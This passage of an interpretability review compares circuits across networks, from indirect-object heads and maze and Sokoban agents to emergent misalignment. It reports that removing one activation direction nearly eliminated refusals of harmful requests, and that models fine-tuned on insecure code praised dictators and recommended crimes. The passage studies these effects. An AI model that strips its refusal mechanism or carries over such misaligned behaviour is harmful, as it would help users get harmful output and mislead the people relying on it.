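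The heads are also in different places. The three in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, and belong to a group that Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), the original study of this circuit. These heads steer later "name-mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the other name to the end of the sentence. Swapping the steering heads redirects all the name movers at once, which may be why so few heads are enough. In each seed model, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. The swaps show that these two heads together carry the answer, but not whether each one steers or copies.

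### What the threshold does to the count

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and the circuit sizes depend on it. At 95%, two of the five models that differ only in their seed need three heads, while the other three still need two. At 91%, GPT-2 small would need four heads instead of three, because its best set of three succeeds only 90.5% of the time.

He and colleagues describe such jumps as cliffs. M_τ is the size of the smallest set of heads that clears a threshold, so a tiny change in one success rate can change the count by a whole head. This happened in the second half of training for the model with seed 21, when the success rate of its best pair was 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% at five successive checkpoints. The circuit size at a 95% threshold therefore went from two to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. Someone who saw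 only the counts might think that the network had added a head to the circuit and later dropped it. At a 90% threshold, the count would not have changed, since a pair was enough at every checkpoint.

A narrow margin also makes a count expensive to confirm. He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average number of swaps needed to establish that some set of heads passes the threshold. If the set's true success rate is τ + Δ and the gap Δ is small, the limit is roughly

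n ≈ 2τ(1 − τ) · ln(1/α) / Δ²

where α is the accepted probability of asserting a false claim. With τ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and a gap of half a percentage point, n is about 21,600. With a gap of five points, it is only about 200. In practice, their procedure needed a median of 93,916 swaps to confirm that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small, but 391 to confirm that two suffice in the model with seed 81.

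Researchers usually test a circuit on one batch of prompts and judge it by the average result. He et al. found that when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### Thirty networks that compute parity

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if it has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to compute parity. Each network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries six numbers (the hidden units) from step to step. The networks differed in their random seeds, and all 30 gave the right answer for every string of six symbols.

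The swap works much as it does with names. A network reads a base string, such as 110, and separately a donor string, such as 100. The researchers replace some of the six hidden numbers from the base with the corresponding numbers from the donor, and the network then reads an ending, such as 010. The base string has parity 0 and the ending has parity 1, so the answer without a swap is 1. The donor string has parity 1, so a successful swap changes the answer to 0.

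At the 90% threshold, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A network can use several units for a single bit of information by storing it along a direction they share. Suppose three units sum to −1 when the parity is 0 and +1 when it is 1, with each contributing a third. Swapping two of them moves the total from −1 to +⅓, which favours the donor's answer only weakly. Because the networks' outputs are sampled from their predicted probabilities, such a weak signal could easily fall short of 90%. A network that divided the same bit between two units would need only two. The counts may therefore reflect how widely each network spreads the bit, not how it works out parity. Swapping activations along a direction instead of unit by unit would help settle this, and He and colleagues note that their method also applies to learned subspaces.

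They also built two systems with clearly different mechanisms. One has four noisy units, each computing the parity of the other three. The second is a chain in which each unit imperfectly copies the one before it. They chose the noise levels so that the relation between the input and the output two steps later is exactly the same in both. Tests at that delay can't distinguish the systems, however many are run, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. The match depends on the delay, so the systems share a function only over a very narrow range of conditions.

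### Circuits that recur

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) is more reassuring. It found consistent circuits for the indirect-object task in Pythia models of different sizes, according to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). A change in the number of heads doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the same method could depend on two heads at one checkpoint and three at the next, or on different heads in a small model and a large one.

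He and colleagues' own tests on larger models give mixed support for consistency. They certified circuit sizes in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, registering each claim before the first test. Three Qwen2.5 models answered questions about capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest needed three heads, the middle one two and the largest three, so the count didn't grow with the model. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this, because the middle model needed one head fewer than the others at 50%, 90% and 95%. They tested only one model of each size, though, so a different seed might have given a different order.

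The same paper found more similarity in how models refuse harmful requests. In five models, four from Qwen2.5 and one from IBM's Granite family, removing a single direction from the activations cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding one such direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Refusal in each model therefore depends on such a direction, but the models could still differ in how they decide that a request is harmful.

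Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a different language task in Pythia-14M. "Lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and some heads link the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Rivière and Trott compared nine copies of the model trained from different seeds. All nine improved sharply at similar points in training, and in every copy attention to the deciding word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the copies and layer 4 in the rest.

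Rivière and Trott suggest that networks of the same design, trained on the same data, can implement the same capability through different mechanisms, and they compare this to biological neural circuits. Their evidence from the seeds is about where heads attend and when the models improve. They showed that disabling two of the heads in layer 3 harms the main released version of Pythia-14M, but they didn't repeat that experiment in the nine copies.

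They also found that in Pythia-14M, almost entirely separate heads attended to the deciding word when it was a verb and when it was a noun, while some heads in the larger Pythia-410M handled both. The mechanisms seem to differ, but the larger model also matched human judgments of word meaning far better, explaining 52% of their variation compared with 15%. As with the rewired ferrets, this difference in performance means the two models are not an example of one function with two realizers.

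Some differences between circuits come from the method used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must predict D when A B C appears again. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, and added a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency. They ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output most.

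The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only in one frequency band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model with more than 70 million weights, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the computation. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. Networks often have several routes for the same information, and the search can keep a different one on each run.

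The searches could find a real difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, the same procedure found that the two circuits differed in function as well as structure. The procedure's main limitation is that it doesn't test for differences between word positions or features inside a component.

This problem affects any comparison that runs an automatic search once per network and counts the shared connections, because two runs on the same network might also disagree. It doesn't affect He and colleagues' counts for the seed models, because they tested every head and every pair of heads instead of pruning.

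### Variants of one task inside one network

Circuits can also vary with the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, rewrote four standard tasks while keeping the rule that links input to answer. In the indirect-object task, for example, they used three people instead of two, or replaced names with single letters. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested each circuit on the other variants.

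Their measure of whether a circuit C explains a network G is its faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, and ∅ is the network with the whole circuit disabled. A circuit that fully reproduces the network's behaviour gets 1, and one that does no better than the disabled network gets 0.

In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit carried over, and in 7 neither did. The indirect-object task had 21 of these pairs, of which 3 carried over both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither way. None of the seven indirect-object pairs in GPT-2 small carried over both ways.

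Rai and colleagues take the seven complete failures as their strongest evidence that variants of one task can use different mechanisms. A transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other, as a circuit for three people might also handle two, or the mechanisms might only partly overlap. There is also some reason for caution about the failures, because the researchers counted a drop in faithfulness as real only if it exceeded a margin for noise, and they estimated that margin by resampling the test prompts. This doesn't show how much the circuit would change if they repeated the search.

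These results don't conflict with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, since both groups judged circuits by whether they work on other inputs. The copying mechanism stayed intact when the words became more or less common, but the indirect-object circuit often didn't when the form of the sentence changed. Any claim that two networks share a circuit for this task therefore has to specify which sentences it covers. The head counts from He and colleagues apply to sentences like those in their 12 templates, which all name two people and then repeat one of them.

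### Do the networks pass the four-part test?

The six models in the table easily meet the sameness condition on those templates. GPT-2 small's accuracy of 99.6% is within the five seed models' range of 98.9% to 99.8%.

The difference condition requires a difference in kind, so a different number of heads isn't enough. Three people pushing a car use the same method as two. Likewise, if every head in the set steers the name movers in the same way, a third head only shares the work. The extra head would matter if it did a different job, but counting heads can't show whether it does.

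The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, but the layer can matter because a head can pass information only to later layers. All three key heads in GPT-2 small come before the main name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10. The pair in each seed model includes a head in one of those two layers. If that head copies the name itself, the steps are divided among heads differently in the seed models than in GPT-2 small, which would be a good candidate for a difference in kind. Researchers could check by letting the swap in that head affect only the final scores in one test and only the attention of later heads in another.

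In Pythia-14M, the shift from layer 3 to layer 4 probably matters less, because a head that links "marinated" to "lamb" may do exactly the same thing one layer later.

If GPT-2 small and the seed models differ in kind, they meet the relevance condition. Adding a third head to the swap raises its success rate in GPT-2 small from 46.6% to 90.5%, so the way the model distributes the answer among its heads is part of how it produces the right name.

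The lack of other networks becomes a problem for the distinctness condition. The best pairs in the five seed models succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, compared with 46.6% in GPT-2 small. This gap is large relative to the spread among the seeds, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. But GPT-2 small is the only one of the six trained with OpenAI's recipe, so the comparison remains undecided, as it did for Qwen and DeepSeek.

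The seed models don't seem to fall into two distinct kinds. At the 95% threshold, three of them need two heads and the other two need three heads, but the model with seed 21 crossed that threshold twice during a single training run.

Counts are a poor way to look for clusters because they take only whole-number values, so they sort networks into groups even if the underlying success rates vary smoothly. The thirty parity networks fall into groups of two, three and four units partly for this reason, and without the success rates behind the counts there are no grounds for treating the groups as three kinds of network. Layer numbers have the same problem. Rivière and Trott describe the split between layers 3 and 4 as bimodal, but the layers are adjacent, so nine networks spread narrowly around one typical depth could produce the same split.

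### Several explanations of one network

So far, the comparison has assumed that each network has one mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two short algorithms for XOR use different intermediate steps:

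| A | B | A or B | not both | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both" and outputs 1 if both statements are true. The other computes "A and not B" and "B and not A" and outputs 1 if either is true. They go through different states, since only the first algorithm's intermediate values distinguish the inputs 0, 0 from 1, 1.

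Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of each algorithm to groups of neurons and tested the match with swaps like those for the indirect-object task. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 perfect matches to different parts of the network. Starting from the network instead, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error and 25 logic-gate interpretations that fitted the activations exactly. Many incompatible explanations of the same network thus met the standards that researchers use to accept an explanation.

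Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. But someone asking whether two networks share a mechanism may get different answers depending on which explanation they pick for each. Suppose algorithms a and b both fit one network, and algorithms b and c both fit another. A researcher who finds a in the first and c in the second will conclude that the mechanisms differ, while one who finds b in both will conclude that they are the same.

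To show that two networks work differently, a researcher has to find different circuits and also show that the explanation of each network fails on the other. The second step is harder, for the same reason that He and colleagues needed far more swaps to show that no smaller set of heads suffices than to show that one particular set does. Ruling out every pair of heads in one of their larger models took between 100,000 and 330,000 swaps.

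Showing that two networks use the same algorithm has the opposite problem. If the standards are loose enough for many algorithms to fit each network, the two are likely to share at least one, so a match is weak evidence that they work the same way. Stricter standards can help. In each of He and colleagues' five seed models, many sets of heads carried the answer, but only one pair did so more than 90% of the time. Requiring the smallest set identifies which heads to study, but not which algorithm they carry out.

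Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by comparing how networks respond to the same interventions before describing either one. Swapping the best pair of heads changes the answer 46.6% of the time in GPT-2 small and at least 90.5% of the time in the seed models, whichever algorithm researchers attribute to them. If two networks responded alike to every such swap, any explanation that the swaps support for one would also fit the other, so researchers could say that the networks work the same way even if several explanations fit both.

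## Agents that move towards a target: a grid world, a maze and Sokoban

A network adds two numbers or supplies a missing name in a single step, but it usually needs many steps to pursue a goal. Researchers have looked inside three networks that work towards a target this way: a language model that moves through a grid, a network that walks through mazes to a piece of cheese, and a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

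### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, on rotated grids and locked doors. The prompt told the model to reach the goal square, whereas the maze and Sokoban networks acquired their goals in training.

The model could see the whole grid, so the researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the best moves and compared the model's moves with these. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. More walls also led to more mistakes. The drop on larger grids could mean the model pursues the square less consistently there, or just that it is worse at finding the way.

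The model also sometimes went off course towards a key it didn't need. When the grid had a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal square and the key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its main goal was still to reach the square, which it did in 98.9% of the runs without a door. But an agent that ignored keys could score just as well and have slightly different goals.

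To find out what the model represented, they trained *probes*, small models that predict a fact from a network's activations. Each probe took some of the model's activations and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On grids 11 squares wide, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The better probe nearly always found the goal but often labelled the squares around it as the goal too. Its best guess of the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

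The model therefore seems to have a blurred map of the grid. However, a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself, so it might assemble a map that the model never uses. To check, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% were optimal on the real grid. If the model were following the decoded map, that map should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did.

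On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. But there are only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so many mistakes would match even an inaccurate map by chance.

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves, and the probes gave different results before and after this reasoning. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were hard to decode at either stage. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the next action. This is plausible, but the model has usually settled on a move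 by the time it finishes reasoning, so we would expect that move to be easy to decode.

They also tried to redirect the model by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed its moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. Neither result shows where the model represents a goal or which internal state selects its actions. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, and replacing every layer at the last token is much like replacing its answer.

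### Cheese in the corner

In the maze experiment, behaviour was the harder part to interpret. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. They always put the cheese in a top-right region, which ranged from one square wide for the first network to 15 for the last. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the network trained with cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares.

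If the cheese is always in the corner square, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" require exactly the same moves. Let D be the record of a network's moves in N such mazes. Then

P(D | goal is the cheese) / P(D | goal is the corner) = 1

however large N is, if an agent with either goal would be equally competent. A million mazes would tell us no more than one. To separate the two goals, we need a maze in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge.

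Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze and looked at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. From 10,000 random mazes, they dropped those that weren't useful for telling the two goals apart, because they had no decision square or had the cheese in the 5×5 region. This left 5,239 mazes. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it went towards the top-right corner, and in a few it reached neither.

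A simple statistical model used three distances to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether the network would reach the cheese. The network was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, or far from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line. The straight-line effect is odd, because the distance through walls should not matter to an agent that has to walk around them. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, and that the network has several goals that depend on the context.

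Its training roughly rewarded this, because an agent far from the top right could always make progress by heading there and needed to look for the cheese only once it was close. One could also describe the network as having a single goal, such as reaching the corner but taking any cheese that isn't too far out of the way. Neither description is the same as "reach the cheese", and that matters more than which of the two we choose.

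Equal behaviour on a test set therefore doesn't show that two networks have the same goal. The networks trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, while the 13 trained with larger regions did. All 15 could encounter mazes with the cheese in the corner square during training, and in those mazes they would presumably all walk to the corner. Someone who tested them only there would wrongly conclude that they meet the sameness condition.

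### Channels that track the cheese

The activations about halfway through the maze network form 128 *channels*, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from other mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels affect the network mainly through the location of the cheese, but carry some other information too.

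They could also redirect the network by hand. Setting one activation in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, often made it walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the way from the start to a chosen square and computed the geometric mean,

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps. In mazes 13 squares wide, P averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These values are more modest than they look. If P is 0.695 on a ten-step route, the network walks the route without a wrong step only 0.695¹⁰ ≈ 2.6% of the time. Squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to steer it to. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any change to the channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese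 as well.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal, but the channels seem to hold information that the goal uses, namely the location of the cheese. Moving the signal in the channels makes the network act much as it would if someone had moved the cheese. It sometimes goes to the false location and sometimes heads for the corner.

Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference, the "cheese vector", from the network's activations made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector a second time did not make the network any more likely to go for the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about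 two squares of the same place, whereas a state that made the network seek cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

A vector for the top-right corner comes closer to representing a goal. Mini and colleagues made it by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further into that corner. Adding the vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, and they suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. But subtracting the vector did not make the network less likely to go there, as it should have if the vector were a simple priority signal.

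### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board 8 squares wide. Heading straight for the nearest target often fails, because the agent cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost.

Several studies examine networks that use a design Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The design has three recurrent layers, which pass information from one move to the next and run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one position for every square of the board. The network has no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. It learns from rewards, such as +10 for solving a level and −0.1 for each step.

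Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on one such network. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which direction. The probe had a vector w_k for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never), and its prediction was the answer with the largest product w_k·g, where g is the list of 32 activations at that square. When the predictions were drawn on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

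The same vectors can also change the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one.

With changes to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With vectors from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 200 levels of each type were 25 hand-made levels in eight rotated or reflected versions, so they were less varied than 200 separately designed levels. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route, so successful interventions changed the network's route without preventing it from solving the level.

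The network's plans also improve with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more closely. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that such a network sometimes delays an irreversible push by moving in cycles, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

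Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be read without probes. They classified 59 of their network's 96 channels as *path channels*, most of which stand for one direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap.

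They also worked out how the network builds its routes. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and the target is on square 5, so the box must be pushed right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version, the box activates the "box right" channel at square 1, and the target activates it at square 4. The network's weights then copy activity one square forwards from the box's end, to square 2, and one square backwards from the target's end, to square 3, which completes the route. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route in the same way and erase it. When the researchers forced the values at one wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall.

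Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. The evidence for planning is strong, but the goal is again easy to misdescribe. The network takes whichever route is completed first. If two are completed at the same time, it takes the one with the stronger signal. The penalty for each step rewards short solutions, and in ordinary levels the first route completed is usually the shortest, because routes grow about one square at a time, just as the corner was usually a good guide to the cheese. To separate length from completion time, they started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter.

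They looked for the same parts in four more networks trained from other random seeds. In each network, an automatic search found 28 to 36 planning channels, covering both near and distant moves, and the weights that extend routes. Most of the networks also had connections through which competing directions suppress each other. This is good evidence that the mechanism recurs, but the search looked only for parts known from the original network, so it would have missed a different mechanism alongside them.

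### What represents the target

| | Language model in a grid | Maze network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The prompt | Training | Training |
| What represents the target | A blurred map that needs a non-linear probe | Eleven channels with high values at the cheese, and probably other parts | Channels with high values at the targets, and routes that grow back from them |
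| How the network chooses a move | By written reasoning, which leaves the next move easier to decode | By a pull towards nearby cheese and a pull towards the corner | By following a stored route |
| Effect of intervening | The move changes only if researchers replace all layers at once | The agent often walks to a false location | The agent takes a longer route to the same outcome |

In the bottom row, the maze intervention changed where the target seemed to be, while the Sokoban intervention changed the route to it. Neither changed the network's goal, for example by making the network avoid the cheese or push boxes off their targets. Such a change would be the most direct evidence of a goal state.

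### One goal in three designs?

There is no evidence that the three networks meet the sameness condition for multiple realization, because nobody has put any two of them in the same environment. They all move towards a target and have very different designs, but two of them have to move themselves to a place, while the third has to move boxes.

We could describe the goal loosely enough to include all three, perhaps as "get something to a target". Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain implies that we should then describe the mechanisms just as loosely. Each network represents where the target is and uses this to choose its moves, so at this level the three share a kind of mechanism as well as a goal.

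In finer detail, the mechanisms probably differ. The Sokoban network stores a route for every box, and nothing like this is known in the maze network. But the goals also differ at this level. The language model tends to move towards keys, the maze network tends to move towards a corner, and the Sokoban network shows no sign of either tendency. Some of the apparent difference in mechanism may also come from the researchers' tools. Bush and colleagues needed probes to find plans that Taufeeque and colleagues later read directly from the channels of a similar network. A better tool might also find a much clearer map in the language model.

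The relevance condition holds best for the Sokoban network, where interventions on the stored routes change its behavior. It holds partly for the maze network, where the cheese channels influence its moves but other parts also track the cheese. Whether it holds for the language model is undecided. For the distinctness condition, only the Sokoban network was trained from several seeds, which show how much its mechanism normally varies.

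A fairer comparison would keep the game the same and change only the network's design. Taufeeque and colleagues report that a *ResNet*, a network without recurrence, solved 97.9% of ordinary Sokoban levels, against 99.3% for the recurrent network. On hard levels, the ResNet solved 26.2% and the recurrent network 42.8%. The two could therefore share a function over ordinary levels, but the gap on hard levels suggests they may not share it in unfamiliar situations. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet also plans in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed only the recurrent design, and they caution that other designs may learn a different algorithm.

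None of these studies matched two networks on a goal in new situations and also compared their mechanisms. Mini and colleagues compared how networks trained with different cheese regions behaved in new mazes, and found that distance from the corner reduced cheese-seeking in all 13 that pursued cheese outside the corner region. But they looked for cheese channels mainly in one network. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the mechanisms of five Sokoban networks, but not how they behave when a level offers two outcomes that training never separated.

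The maze networks would be a good place to test for a shared goal and a shared mechanism together. A researcher could train several seeds for each cheese region, then group networks whose choices between cheese and corner in the same mazes agree about as often as those of two seeds from one region. The researcher could then make the same changes inside each network, such as moving the cheese signal to a new square, and see whether the networks in a group respond alike. If they do, they probably share a mechanism as well as a goal. If their responses fall into separate clusters even though the networks make the same choices, the goal would be implemented in more than one way.

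## Fine-tuned models that become broadly misaligned

Researchers discovered the maze network's tendency to head for the corner only when they moved the cheese. Language models can behave even more unexpectedly after training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes.

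*Emergent misalignment* is when fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on bad medical, legal or financial advice has the same effect as training on insecure code, and that even odd aesthetic preferences can produce it.

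As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the broad misalignment largely disappeared in this version. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the intent implied by the examples seems to matter.

To measure the effect, researchers usually ask a model open-ended questions and have a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rates depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed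 in advance.

So different training data seem to produce the same unwanted change. If a single mechanism causes it, a researcher who finds that mechanism in one misaligned model knows where to look in the next.

### One direction for several datasets

Most of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each table of weights W and trains a small addition to it,

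W′ = W + BA

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. The number r is the rank. At rank 1, everything the addition contributes to a layer's output lies along one vector, so LoRA can change a model only in a few directions at a time.

Researchers compute a misalignment direction by subtracting a model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones, as they would to compute a steering vector. They compare the directions from two models by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is −1 if the directions are opposite.

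*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared models fine-tuned on different datasets and found nearly the same misalignment direction in each. According to Nadaf's account of the results, the cosine similarity between two models' directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers.

They also removed the direction v, scaled to length 1, by replacing the activations h with h − (v·h)v. Doing this at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in two models trained on other data with other LoRA settings. The direction therefore has a causal role in misalignment, and this role is shared across fine-tunes. Soligo and colleagues wrote that the full representation could have several dimensions.

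### Where the agreement breaks down

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that in three of the datasets behind such results, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, a user asks for advice. They compared these with other datasets, including one of insecure code and one of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and taste examples as programming exercises with the same content.

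| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

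The high similarity holds between directions from advice and chat datasets, but mostly disappears when one of the two datasets is code. Format seems to matter as well as content, since medical advice written as code gives a direction only moderately similar to that of ordinary medical advice.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Before any removal, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in another fine-tune of the same base, trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.28%. This comparison didn't include a random direction, so removing almost any direction might disturb the model, though other experiments make that less likely. When Nadaf removed random directions from a different model throughout its training, its misalignment was 27.5%, compared with 27.7%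 without the removal.

A high cosine can mislead because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose they vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, and two models have the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If we divide the first coordinate by 10 so that activations vary equally along both axes, the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. This correction is called whitening.

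Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, whitened the misalignment directions from four datasets in Qwen2.5-32B. The cosine between the finance and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Among the six pairs, insecure code and medical advice had the highest cosine, 0.27, and the rest were between 0.03 and 0.12. All six were higher than for directions unrelated to misalignment, so the datasets share something, but it's a small part of each direction.

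Unlike most studies in this area, this one also measured how much the direction varies when only the random seed changes. Directions from separate LoRA runs on the same insecure code had whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so they agree far more closely across seeds than across datasets.

The two groups disagree about which datasets produce similar directions. Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions from code and medicine were the closest pair, while Li and colleagues found them nearly perpendicular. Whitening and differences between the base models could account for this. The groups agree that one dataset's direction may do nothing useful in a model trained on another. In Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction from insecure code did not reduce it.

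### The same attention heads

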